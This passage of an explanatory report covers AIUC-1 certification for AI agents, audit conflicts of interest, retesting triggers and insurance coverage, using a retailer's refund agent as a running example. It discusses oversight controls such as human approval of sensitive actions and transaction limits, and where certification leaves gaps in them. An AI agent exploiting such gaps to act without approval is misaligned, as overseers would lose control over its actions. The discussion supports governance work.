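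In the July 2026 version, the controls a company should have include limits on the number and value of transactions, but human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary option. An agent could therefore be certified even if no person ever approves a refund. Making approval optional is defensible because people seldom refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but the retailer shouldn't assume that a certified agent needs human approval for sensitive actions.

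AIUC-1 certification involves more serious conflicts of interest than ordinary audits. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. It also helps applicants close gaps before it tests them (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives them some reason to be strict, but only about the losses they insure.

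Zeltser also points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools. A vendor's certificate may not cover the retailer's tokens, roles or $200 rule. AIUC likewise told the financial watchdog that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured its own agent properly. The retailer should read the full report to see which tools and model version the audit covered, and test the rest itself.

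#### What triggers a repeat

Annual audits are too infrequent for an agent that changes every month. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year and after significant changes. AIUC's submission lists wider permissions, higher approval thresholds and serious incidents as reasons for a new assessment, in addition to the new models and tools that should already prompt the retailer's own review. It recommends retesting only the affected controls if the company can show that the rest are unchanged.

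The AIUC-1 standard requires the certified company itself to define which changes need formal approval, for instance one that moves test results by 10 per cent, and to test them before release. Outside tests are quarterly, so a vendor that replaces its model the day after one could rely on its own results for almost three months.

Accountants may soon offer another option. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA, working with AIUC, is piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents and expects to launch it fully in early 2027.

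### What insurers ask

Insurers have a different incentive from auditors because they pay for insured losses. Little is public about how they examine agents, and practice seems to vary. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an expert who sees insurers starting to look for human review of AI-assisted client messages and for logging and auditing of AI outputs. The underwriter Counterpart uses more than 2,000 data points on governance, compliance and responsible AI use, according to Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage*. Even a long questionnaire may show only that policies and settings exist. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, von Gablenz, who works on AI insurance, calls new underwriting questions insufficient and describes a team of scientists looking for ways to measure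 the risk.

Many companies may not know whether their existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, argues that most of this risk falls under policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* gives the report's figure as more than 90 per cent. AIUC sells an alternative to these policies, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The law firm Fenwick reports that a growing number of insurers are narrowing their AI cover, sometimes through definitions or application questions that customers could easily overlook.

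The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a refund that its agent pays by mistake, with no attacker involved. If the insurance application includes a question about whether a person approves large refunds, the retailer should base its answer on the result of the $201 test. An answer based only on its written refund policy could be wrong, and the insurer might then dispute the claim.
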